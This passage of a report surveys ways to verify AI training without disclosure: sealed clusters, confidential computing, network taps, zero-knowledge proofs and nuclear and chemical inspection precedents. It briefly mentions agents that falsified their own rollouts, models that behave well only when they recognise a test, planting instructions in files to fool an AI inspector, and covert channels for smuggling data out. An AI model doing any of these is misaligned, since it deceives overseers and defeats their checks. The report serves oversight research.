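The cluster could be much smaller than the developer's own. Re-running 45 two-hour segments would take the original chips about four days, so a cluster with 1% as many chips would need about a year. If the developer saved checkpoints ten times as often, each segment would be a tenth as long, and the smaller cluster could re-run 45 of them in less than six weeks. But the cluster needs enough memory to hold the model. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 405 billion weights would need about 6.5 terabytes, or at least 36 of NVIDIA's B200 chips.

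### The two sides need to trust different things

The verifier has to trust that the cluster computed the right answer, and the developer has to trust that only the answer gets out. Both can read the checking program in advance and agree on its hash. The verifier can confirm that the program does the test properly, and the developer can confirm that it doesn't hide pieces of the weights in its output.

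Inspecting the chips is much harder. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage.

Using a second computer from a different manufacturer helps the verifier but can hurt the developer. If both computers have to report a pass, a cheat has to corrupt both. But the weights are then on two machines, and either could leak them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) note this trade-off for their own system in *Attestable Audits*, where one compromised machine would be enough to expose the secret.

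The developer therefore cares more about how well the cluster is isolated than about how many machines it has. Shavit's cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, and the developer must be able to verify both.

### How much could leak?

If the cluster may send out only one megabyte a day, an 810-gigabyte checkpoint would take about 2,200 years to leave, or about 550 years if it were compressed to a quarter of its size. A page of training settings is about three kilobytes, so it could leave on the first day, along with 300 other pages.

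A limit on the amount of data therefore does almost nothing to protect training methods, so the two sides also have to restrict what the cluster can output. If it reports only a pass or a fail for each of 45 segments, it releases 45 bits. The page of settings contains about 24,000 bits, so smuggling it out through the verdicts would take more than 500 such audits.

But a verifier that can choose its questions freely needs far fewer bits. It could ask whether the learning rate was above 0.0003, then narrow the range with each answer. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one value from 1,024. The developer should therefore insist on a fixed list of tests, which the verifier cannot change in response to earlier results.

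There are also less obvious ways to send a message:

- **Spare digits:** If the cluster reports an error of 0.0213847, a dishonest program could hide information in the last few digits. Rounding to 0.02 removes most of this.
- **Timing:** A program that can choose the second at which it reports a result has 86,400 choices in a day, which is enough to convey about 16 bits. The cluster could instead release all its results at a fixed time.
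- **Deliberate faults:** A machine that crashes on purpose can convey one bit each time. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

These precautions apply while the check is running. Wiping the cluster afterwards stops anyone from recovering the files later, for example by taking a drive. Wiping it beforehand helps the verifier by removing any program the developer might have left there to fake the results.

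The developer can check that the machine has been wiped. In a method Cankaya describes, someone fills the machine's entire memory with incompressible random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine had kept a hidden copy of the weights, it would not have room for all the random data and would fail to return some of the pieces in time. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of connected servers, and hours for their solid-state drives.

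The machine must also be unable to fetch the missing pieces from another computer, so unplugging its network cables is safest. Drives can have spare capacity that ordinary software cannot reach, which is one reason for Shavit's rule against permanent storage. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun early experiments with this kind of wiping.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to seal off part of an ordinary computer, so the check doesn't need a separate building. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works on a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA AI chips.

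The checking program starts in a protected area of the server. The Intel processor encrypts that area's memory with keys that the data centre's software never holds. In a step called attestation, the processor and the AI chips then sign a statement listing the software they have loaded. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. The developer compares the statement with the program that both sides agreed on, and sends the key that decrypts its weights only if the two match.

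The weights stay encrypted as they travel between the processor and the AI chips, and the hardware decrypts them only inside the protected area. The data centre's owner, who can normally read everything on the machine, should therefore never see the decrypted weights.

The attestation identifies the software but does not show that the software is free of mistakes. It shows which model the developer loaded only if the program hashes the weights and includes the hash in the signed statement. Both sides have to trust Intel and NVIDIA to have designed the chips properly and kept their signing keys safe, but they no longer need to trust the data centre's staff or its software.

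### A trial audit of a small model

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety tests this way. They used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of confidential computing, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion weights.

The sealed area, or enclave, first creates an encryption key and proves that it is running the agreed software. The developer uses the key to encrypt the model, the auditor uses it to encrypt the test questions, and both send their encrypted files to the enclave. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test and releases one overall score. It also signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and posts the statement to a public log.

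The auditor's questions also stay secret, so the developer cannot train its model on them for the next audit. The design also guards against a developer having one model checked and selling another. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. This protects only customers whose requests go through such an enclave.

The trial used 500 prompts from each of three test sets covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclave could not use AI chips, so the model ran on four cores of an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an NVIDIA L40S chip without an enclave. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the NVIDIA chip. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of an AI chip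 accounted for most of the remaining difference.

The enclave also had little memory, so the researchers shrank the model by storing each weight in four bits. The shrunken model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the NVIDIA chip, though a difference in how much text the two could process at once may explain part of the gap. An auditor who tests a shrunken model may therefore underestimate what the full model can do. Schnabl and colleagues would have the enclave do the shrinking and sign a statement linking the two versions. The statement would prove that the shrunken model came from the full one, but not that it behaves the same way.

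The trial is good evidence that two parties can test a model without showing each other their files. But the model was public, so nobody had a strong reason to attack the enclave, and the trial used no training records.

### Newer chips have mostly solved the speed problem

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on eight B200 chips with confidential mode on and off. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, confidential mode reduced speed by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. It slowed training by 10% to 13% for two models with about 41 and 43 billion weights. Poorly configured software could cause an avoidable 30% to 40% loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss of speed on an older chip.

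Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in showing that the technology is fast. They measured only speed and assumed the technology was secure. All eight chips were in one server, with about 1.5 terabytes of memory between them. Re-running a segment of training for a 405-billion-weight model would require several such servers, and they did not measure the slowdown from encrypting traffic between servers. Still, a verifier that has to re-run only a sample could easily tolerate a slowdown of 13%, or even 50%.

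A smaller problem is that confidential mode blocks a feature that lets one chip send the same data to many others at once, so some software has to combine the chips' results in a different way. This could add to the noise in a re-run and affect the comparison of checkpoints, so the two sides would need to measure the effect before they agreed on a tolerance.

Developers could avoid much of the re-running if the original training took place on hardware that signed a record of it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype called AICert, which uses a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the software that started the machine, then links the training code and data to the resulting weights. A similar system could be especially useful for reinforcement learning, because it could sign each rollout and score when the machine produced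 it.

AICert was far from ready for this use. It worked only for fine-tuning, with public data, on Microsoft's cloud. No outsider had audited it, and its makers had not tested how well it resisted attack. It also cannot help with a model whose training has already finished.

### What physical attacks mean for the seal

Researchers have published several kinds of attack on confidential computing. Some infer secrets from side effects of a calculation, such as its timing. Others interfere with the processor or give it false information about where its data is in memory. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and fairly cheap equipment could extract the keys that recent server processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for software that never ran.

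Chip manufacturers generally don't promise that their products will prevent physical attacks like these. That is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, because the cloud company's staff have little reason to take the server apart. It is less reassuring for an audit, because one of the parties may have the machine. A developer holding the machine could forge a passing result, and a verifier holding it could try to read the weights.

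Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, and a verifier can then refuse attestations from machines that still run the old version. This restores the verifier's confidence in future checks but doesn't help a developer whose weights have already leaked.

For oversight within one country, the two sides can guard against tampering by putting the machine in a locked cage with cameras and seals, and both watching anyone who opens it. A company that wants to appear compliant would take a considerable risk by tampering with the hardware under those conditions. But this gives up some of the convenience of confidential computing, because the two sides have to guard a room again.

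In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect basic confidential tests of models to be possible soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Physical protection can't entirely make up for this, because each government might suspect that the manufacturer had put in a back door for the other, and guards would not notice it.

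### Three computers instead of one trusted chip

Cankaya therefore tries to avoid using any chip that both sides have to trust. His proposal is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and nobody has built the whole system.

The first step is to install network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Taps on the cables into and out of a group of servers would hash everything that crosses them and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and require the developer to produce the data behind them. Because the taps compute the hashes, they commit the developer to the traffic that actually crossed the cables, rather than to a log it wrote itself and could have falsified.

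The developer then loads the chosen data into three small clusters inside its own facility. The developer trusts the equipment in one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters use different hardware and software, and each is cut off from outside networks. All three repeat the calculation and compare their results. If the results match, both sides receive the same short answer. Otherwise, no answer leaves the clusters and the two sides investigate.

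This deals fairly well with the problem of extra machines. A corrupt cluster cannot give a false pass on its own, and it cannot send out part of the weights as its "result" because the other clusters would not produce the same output. To leak the weights, it would have to get data past the physical barrier, perhaps through radio signals or the power cable. Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter. But the three clusters might fill only three server racks, which are much easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre.

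The parts that both sides have to inspect are deliberately simple. For example, a fibre splitter sends the same light down two cables so that both sides see the same signal. It contains no electronics and is basically two pieces of glass fused together. Inspectors could choose one at random, take it away and examine it under a microscope.

Cankaya also describes a way to use fast AI chips that nobody fully trusts. A small trusted device gives the AI chip the inputs to a calculation but not the developer's claimed answer. The AI chip does the calculation, and the trusted device compares the result with the claimed answer. A chip rigged to confirm false claims would not have the claimed answer to copy.

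Taps work less well for checking training than for checking how a developer uses a finished model. When customers use a model, the text going in and out is small enough to record. During training, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so the verifier would have to either treat the whole training cluster as one sealed unit or tap the much faster connections inside it, probably recording only random samples. Taps also provide no information about a data centre the verifier does not know exists.

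The three clusters also have to produce the same answer despite their different hardware. Cankaya reproduced one small model's calculations exactly in software, but only for running the model, not training it, and he had not made the program efficient. For training, it may be easier for each cluster to report only whether the error is within the tolerance, so that they would disagree only in borderline cases.

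### Reading rollouts inside the seal

A pass-or-fail result works well when the check re-runs a training segment, but checking rollouts takes judgement. An AI system could read the rollouts inside the sealed computer. Cankaya describes a method called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model examines private files and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each reply conveys at most two bits, so 1,000 questions would release no more than 250 bytes.

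Running the check on a sealed computer seems quite promising for narrow questions. An AI inspector could look through every saved grader input and report whether any contained the model's chain of thought. A verifier could test the inspector beforehand on examples with known answers. I would be much more suspicious of a one-word answer about whether training gave the model a reason to deceive its developers, because the verifier could not see the evidence or ask a follow-up question.

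The developer could also try to manipulate the inspector by planting instructions in the files, such as one to answer "false". A verifier would need to test the inspector against many such tricks before relying on it.

### Building the seal into AI chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a small security processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant box. In *Part III* of a series of reports on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain that this processor could either produce verifiable claims about what the AI chip had done or restrict what it could do. In one design Scher and Thiergart discuss, the box destroys the AI chip if somebody tries to open it.

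If this worked, a verifier could check training as it happened, on the developer's own chips. For example, the security processor might record samples of the weights and compare them with what the developer had declared. But every AI chip covered by the agreement would need a security processor, whereas a trusted cluster needs special protection only for the chips that run the check.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security features are good enough for agreements between states, because chip companies rush to release new products and their customers cannot easily judge how secure a chip is. One alternative is to give each AI chip two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock the chip if the processors disagree. In Aarne and Petrie's example, this might raise overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

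They also suggest that inspectors take one finished device in every thousand and examine it in detail. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. If it had compromised only one, the chance would be 0.1%.

The verifier is worried about secret training, while the developer is worried about theft of its model. Anyone training a large model in secret would have to compromise many devices, so random inspection would probably catch them after a few batches. But a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model. Inspecting a small sample therefore reassures the verifier much more than the developer, which would still want its own guards and limits on outgoing data.

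### What exists so far

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long several of these technologies would take to develop. The table compares their estimates with what researchers had built by 2026.

| Arrangement | What exists | What nobody has publicly shown | Estimate from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential test of a model | A working prototype with an 8-billion-weight model | A test of a leading developer's secret model between parties that distrust each other | Basic versions "soon" |
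| Confidential re-running of training | Commercial chips, with speed tests on one server | A check of a real training transcript | 1 to 5 years for partial re-running in general |
| Trusted cluster | Designs | A cluster that a developer and a verifier both accept | 1 to 6 years |
| Network taps and air-gapped evaluation | Ordinary taps, which stock exchanges already use, and early experiments on wiping memory | The complete system, or a serious attempt to break it | None for the complete system |
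| FlexHEGs | Designs, and commercial security parts that engineers might adapt | A device that rival states trust | 2 to 5 years |

The estimate for a trusted cluster is wide because nobody knows whether it needs new chips. If it does, designing and manufacturing them could take years. Scher and Thiergart think a simpler version could be ready much sooner if the two sides are willing to rely on guards, searches and staff who have little contact with the outside world. These are estimates of how long the work would take if somebody did it, so a trusted cluster will not necessarily exist by 2030.

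Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to develop trusted clusters, network taps and tamper-proof enclosures, among other things. They expect that states could get around technical verification until there is substantial progress on these problems, and they recommend pilot projects and attempts to break the systems.

A regulator and an AI company could try out a trusted cluster without risking anyone's secrets by using one of the Pythia models, whose weights and training order are already public. The company would act as a developer with a secret model, and a separate team would try to steal the weights or fake a passing result.

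## Can a cryptographic proof replace disclosure?

A sealed computer protects both sides only if both trust its hardware, but a zero-knowledge proof does not require that trust. The developer runs the check on its own machine, with its own decrypted weights, and sends the verifier a short file that proves the result. By late 2026, researchers could produce such proofs for one pass through a medium-sized language model, or for one step of light fine-tuning. Proving every step of a large training run would take far more computation than the training itself. Even if proofs required no extra computation, they would cover only what the verifier had thought to check.

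### Proving a secret colouring

Suppose a woman has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She wants to convince a sceptical friend of this without showing him the map. They could do the following:

1. She swaps the three colours at random, so that all the reds might become blue, for example. She then commits to each country's colour with a separate hash, mixing in a random number so that her friend can't guess the colour.
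2. He picks one border.
3. She reveals the colours on either side of it, and he checks them against the hashes.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

If the map has 20 borders and any two neighbouring regions share a colour, each round has at least a 5% chance of exposing the mistake. After 300 rounds, the prover's chance of going undetected is at most about one in five million. The verifier sees only pairs of different colours, which he could have made up himself. He can't combine them to work out the full colouring, because the prover changes the colours every round.

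*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the properties that any such proof needs. An honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), a dishonest prover almost never can (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the claim is true (zero knowledge).

In the 1980s, cryptographers showed how to turn any claim that a computer can check efficiently, given the secret, into a puzzle like this one. Modern systems use algebra instead of maps. They can also replace the friend's choices with a hash of the commitments, so the prover can produce a single file that anyone can check later.

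### From the map to a training run

In training, the secret is the checkpoints, data and settings. The developer might claim, "I have files that match the hashes I gave you in March, and training on them from checkpoint 611 leads to checkpoint 612." The developer does the calculation and sends a proof. It can use its own chips, because a machine that skipped the work could not produce a valid proof.

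The commitments are still essential. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a much simpler kind of model, defines a proof of training as a proof that the prover knows a dataset from which the training program produces the model. A developer could construct such a dataset after training, so the verifier needs a reason to believe that the developer committed to the one it actually trained on.

Proofs can also show which model a company is running. The company publishes a commitment to the weights that the auditor tested, then attaches a proof to each answer it sends to customers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes such a system, in which the size of the proof does not depend on the size of the model. According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts currently deter a company from secretly substituting a cheaper model.

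### Calculating with encrypted or divided weights

Unlike ordinary encryption, homomorphic encryption preserves arithmetic, so a computer can multiply an encrypted 0.25 by 8 and the result will decrypt to 2. A developer could therefore give encrypted weights to the verifier, who could test the model without being able to read them.

But the result would also be encrypted, and only the developer would have the key. The verifier would need proof that the developer had decrypted the result honestly. The developer would also have to make sure that the verifier had not sent back part of the weights instead of the result.

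*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running an encrypted 128-token prompt through a model with 8 billion weights in 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 chip, 4.5 times faster than an earlier method on the same chip. However, the system hides a customer's prompt from a server that can read the weights, which is almost the reverse of what an audit needs. Encrypting the weights too would make it slower. Adding chips doesn't always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight consumer chips than on four because the connections between them were too slow.

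In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of the secret that is meaningless on its own. A weight of 0.25 might be split into 7.13 on one computer and −6.88 on another. To multiply the weight by 8, each computer multiplies its own share by 8, giving 57.04 and −55.04, which add up to 2. Neither share reveals the weight. But the computers have to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers, and a model does billions of such multiplications.

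Multi-party computation could keep both the weights and the verifier's test questions secret. It normally relies on the computers' owners not pooling their shares of the data, which is a safe assumption if the developer owns one computer and the verifier owns the other. A bigger worry is that one of them might cheat by departing from the protocol. *FuseFSS* (2026), a system for two servers, guarantees secrecy only if both servers follow the protocol.

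Speed is also a problem. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites two systems that take about five and eight minutes per token with a model of 7 billion weights. At the faster speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. The same paper puts the slowdown from confidential computing at under 7%.

### How long proofs take

The times in the table come from Xia, Xu and Wang's (2026) review of the field in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Each system's researchers used different hardware and security settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

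| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 chip |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 124 million | Up to 174 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor |
| Attestable | A generated text | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second on one H100, according to its vendor |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 |
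| VFT | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds on two to four chips |
| zkLLMPoT | A test score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one A100, for the operations measured |

The vendor's figure for Attestable would be a remarkable improvement, but it comes from a blog post that no outside expert has reviewed.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes the first zero-knowledge proofs of LoRA fine-tuning, which cover the model's predictions, the calculation of the update and the update itself. Researchers had previously proved full training only for much smaller networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that the zkDL system could prove an update in under a second for a network with only 10 million weights.

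Xia and colleagues explain that proofs are slow because AI chips work fastest with rounded numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while proof systems need exact arithmetic on whole numbers that can be about 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

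A VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers. At that ratio, proving every step of a 90-day run on the original chips would take nearly 250 years. Proving 45 of 10,000 segments would take about 4.5 times as much computing as the whole training run. Both figures are probably too low, because LoRA updates only a small fraction of a model's weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite a much larger figure in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026). They attribute to Baker and colleagues an estimate that proofs make training about 500,000 times more expensive. But Baker and colleagues' rough estimate was for running a finished model, not for training one. They compared zkLLM's 803 seconds with an ordinary chip's speed of 668 tokens a second, assuming the 803 seconds covered a single token.

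Since the proof covers 2,048 tokens, their ratio should be about 260. Even that comparison is not quite fair, because a chip can read a prompt much faster than it can write new text. For reading a prompt, the ratio is probably in the low thousands. Proofs therefore add a very large overhead, but much less than the 500,000 figure suggests.

### Proving how a model behaves instead of how it was trained

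Liang and colleagues avoid much of the computation by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the verifier then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts them. The developer can't adjust the model to suit the test, because the commitment comes first. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how long the training took, and the verifier can check the proof in less than half a second.

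A verifier could use a cryptographic proof to check how well a model predicts a particular copyrighted passage. If it predicts the passage unusually well, the model may have trained on it. The verifier could also test how likely the model is to refuse a dangerous request. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would still pass, and the proof can't show what the training rewarded.

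The verifier also has to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. And the proof uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so the tested model may behave slightly differently from the one customers use.

### A design for large training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could work for the largest training runs if developers prepared for them in advance and verifiers checked only random samples. Their design works roughly like this:

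1. **Commitment:** Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model and training procedure.
2. **First proof:** The verifier picks training examples at random. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. **Recording:** During training, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. Network taps separately hash the data that passes between servers.
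4. **Challenge:** Once the developer can no longer change the hashes, the verifier picks a step, a part of the calculation and some individual numbers within it.
5. **Proof:** The developer loads its saved weights and repeats that part of the step. A proof program on the developer's machine checks the numbers against the earlier hashes, then checks the arithmetic that connects them.

The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes. The taps provide the only hashes that the developer does not produce itself.

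The program checks the arithmetic by sampling. A quick way to check that C is the product of two large matrices A and B is to pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes about 5,500 times less work than multiplying A by B again. But it requires exact arithmetic, and AI chips round their results, so A(Br) and Cr would differ slightly even when C is right.

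Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead recalculate 4,605 random entries of C, with the same rounding the chip used. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of finding one is less than 0.5%.

### Are the estimates realistic?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly from making the calculations exactly repeatable. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or mid-2029. Nobody had built the design when they published these estimates.

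The estimated overhead comes partly from a test with a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips. Larger runs often split each layer across several chips, and existing methods for making this exactly repeatable cut the speed of the connections between chips by 64% to 89%. The researchers hope new software will solve this.

They estimate that the proofs for a $100 million run would cost about $326,000 in total. That would pay for 10,610 challenges, most covering a single operation and only 10 covering a full step. They estimate that proving one full step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps of their example run would cost $1.4 billion.

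The seven-hour estimate is also for a batch of only 2,048 tokens. A run that used 15 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps would process about 150 million tokens per step. Some of the calculations take longer as the batch grows, so proving a real step could take far more than seven hours unless the verifier also sampled within the batch.

As with re-running, a sample can easily miss a small fraud. If the developer corrupted a single step, the 10,610 challenges would have only about a 10% chance of landing on it, and most challenges would check just one operation in that step.

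The design is more convincing for claims about total computation. The taps would reveal extra training steps, and a larger model would not match the committed weights. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, about half the batches would contain examples missing from the committed dataset. Checking seven random batches would have about a 99% chance of exposing the extra data. The researchers think such an audit might cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

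They list 13 unsolved problems. They think the riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates how to change each weight. Nobody had done this for a complete language model using the same rounded arithmetic as the chips. If it turned out impossible, they would have to redesign the system.

The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training runs spread across several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Many leading models work this way. The researchers say all three can be added without a redesign. That may be optimistic for reinforcement learning, where the developer would also have to prove that the rollouts and scores were genuine. The researchers suggest starting with tasks such as mathematics, where a simple program can mark the answers.

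Other researchers are working on checks that need less computation than a proof but give up some of its certainty or privacy. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), each update leaves a record with short numerical summaries of the weights before and after it. A hash of that record helps determine whether the update is challenged, so the trainer can't know in advance which updates are safe to fake. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee replay random parts of the training, but it does not keep the data private if there is a dispute.

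### Questions the verifier did not think to ask

If proofs became fast to produce and needed little computation, a verifier could settle many narrow questions without seeing any files, such as whether the saved grader inputs contained a model's chain of thought. The verifier and developer would agree on a detector program, and the developer would prove that it ran the program on every committed input and found no chain of thought.

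But an investigator often doesn't know what to look for. Researchers studying the Hugging Face attack found that some agents had falsified their own rollouts. A proof that counted certain commands in those rollouts would have counted the false entries too. The researchers noticed the problem only because they could read the records and follow up on what looked odd.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* suggests that a developer could respond to each audit request by running a new calculation on its private data and proving the answer, so a verifier could ask new questions as it learned more. This would help a good deal, but the verifier would have to write every suspicion as a precise program without seeing the files. Each answer would also reveal something. A proof that 31% of the training data is mathematics would reveal nothing else about the data, but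 competitors would want to know that figure.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no general zero-knowledge method exists for checks that rely on an outside source, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. In one example, a company wants to prove to a partner that a secret drug molecule works. The partner can't repeat the laboratory test without a sample, and the sample would reveal the molecule.

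They also found that the outside source can get around this problem by signing its answers. An expert could read a developer's rollouts and sign a judgement on each one, and the developer could then prove that none of the signed judgements was a finding of deception. But the expert would still have to see the rollouts, so this limits disclosure to one trusted person rather than eliminating it.

An AI inspector could replace the expert, because its judgement is a calculation that the developer can prove was run correctly. At zkLLM's speed, proving that a 13-billion-weight model had read 1,000 rollouts of 2,048 tokens each would take one A100 chip about nine days. That is practical, although real rollouts can be much longer. Even with a valid proof, the inspector's judgement could be wrong. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI systems for this sort of confidential work were one to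 four years away.

Disclosure will therefore probably remain necessary when a check is inconclusive. Baker and colleagues suggest increasing it gradually. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then test the suspicious area more heavily, and then ask for more detailed results. If that failed, the two sides could let people read the files, starting with the developer's own employees and ending with the verifier, who would inspect the code directly. Proofs could make that last step much rarer.

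Like transcripts, proofs cover only the training that a developer declares. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared training as a separate task, in which a verifier has to account for how known data centres are used and look for hidden ones.

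## What if the developer and the verifier answer to rival states?

A developer in one country has little protection against a verifier from a rival one. No court has authority over both governments, and the verifier's government may want the secrets for itself. The verifier also has a harder job than a domestic regulator, because the developer's government may be helping the developer cheat. But states have let foreign inspectors into nuclear and chemical plants for decades, apparently without losing many commercial secrets, and some of the inspectors' methods would also work for AI.

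### Why contracts help less

Suppose an inspector working for the Chinese government memorises a training method at Anthropic and describes it to a developer in Beijing. Anthropic could sue in California, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce the judgment. The US could go to the International Court of Justice only if China had agreed to let the court hear such disputes. Enforcing a ruling would be up to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. An American inspector at DeepSeek would pose the same problem for China.

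The threat of prison is also weaker, because international inspectors usually have immunity similar to a diplomat's. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The men had diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands sent them home instead of prosecuting them.

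States sometimes use inspections as cover for spying. In the 1990s a UN commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, with many inspectors on loan from governments. American officials told reporters in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The UN replaced the commission that year with one whose inspectors were UN employees.

A developer can cheat more easily with its government's help. A domestic regulator can check a developer's claims against the records of its chip supplier or cloud company. But Baker and colleagues assume that in a dispute between states, the chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers may all work together against the verifier. The government can also threaten potential whistleblowers.

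A verifier that finds a violation may not know whether the government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each government to report violations on its own territory, so that the other side could treat silence as a sign of complicity. That would be unfair to a government that did not know about the violation, which could happen in either the United States or China. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for oversight.

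### Nuclear inspections and managed access

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It employs its own inspectors, though a country can refuse individual ones. The agency's standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, obliges it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask for no more information than it needs. If a country considers a design document particularly sensitive, the inspectors must agree to read it on the country's premises instead of taking a copy.

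In 1997 the agency added a model protocol that gives inspectors access to more places. In return, a country can ask for "managed access", which restricts what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. The restrictions must not stop the inspectors from establishing that nothing forbidden is going on.

Enrichment plants are the closest parallel to AI, because the design of a centrifuge is both a commercial secret and a step towards a weapon. In the 1980s, the countries that owned such plants agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. Brazil, however, hid its centrifuges behind panels. After months of argument in 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed that inspectors would see the surrounding pipes and valves but not the machines. For AI, the equivalent would be to let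 a verifier measure what goes into and out of a training cluster without learning the model's architecture.

The standard agreement sets no fine for a leak. The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee, but the country has no way to get its secret back. Political information has leaked more than technology. The agency's confidential reports on Iran have often reached journalists within hours of going to member states. Pakistan obtained stolen centrifuge designs in the 1970s from A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, rather than from an inspector.

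The agency has been less consistent at catching states that cheat. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium. But before 1991 it regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. States can also abuse their right to refuse inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment experts.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

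The OPCW's inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies as well as military sites, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Like IAEA inspectors, they work for the organisation, and a country can reject individual inspectors in advance. They sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it.

The treaty lists ways to manage access when one country accuses another and demands an inspection. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for particular chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter and keep them out of the rest. This last method resembles re-running randomly chosen segments of a training run.

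Sample analysis poses the greatest risk to a company's recipe, because a good instrument can identify almost everything in a flask. Inspectors can therefore use software that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty. American law also forbids them from sending samples abroad for analysis. A country could likewise forbid verifiers from sending checkpoints abroad.

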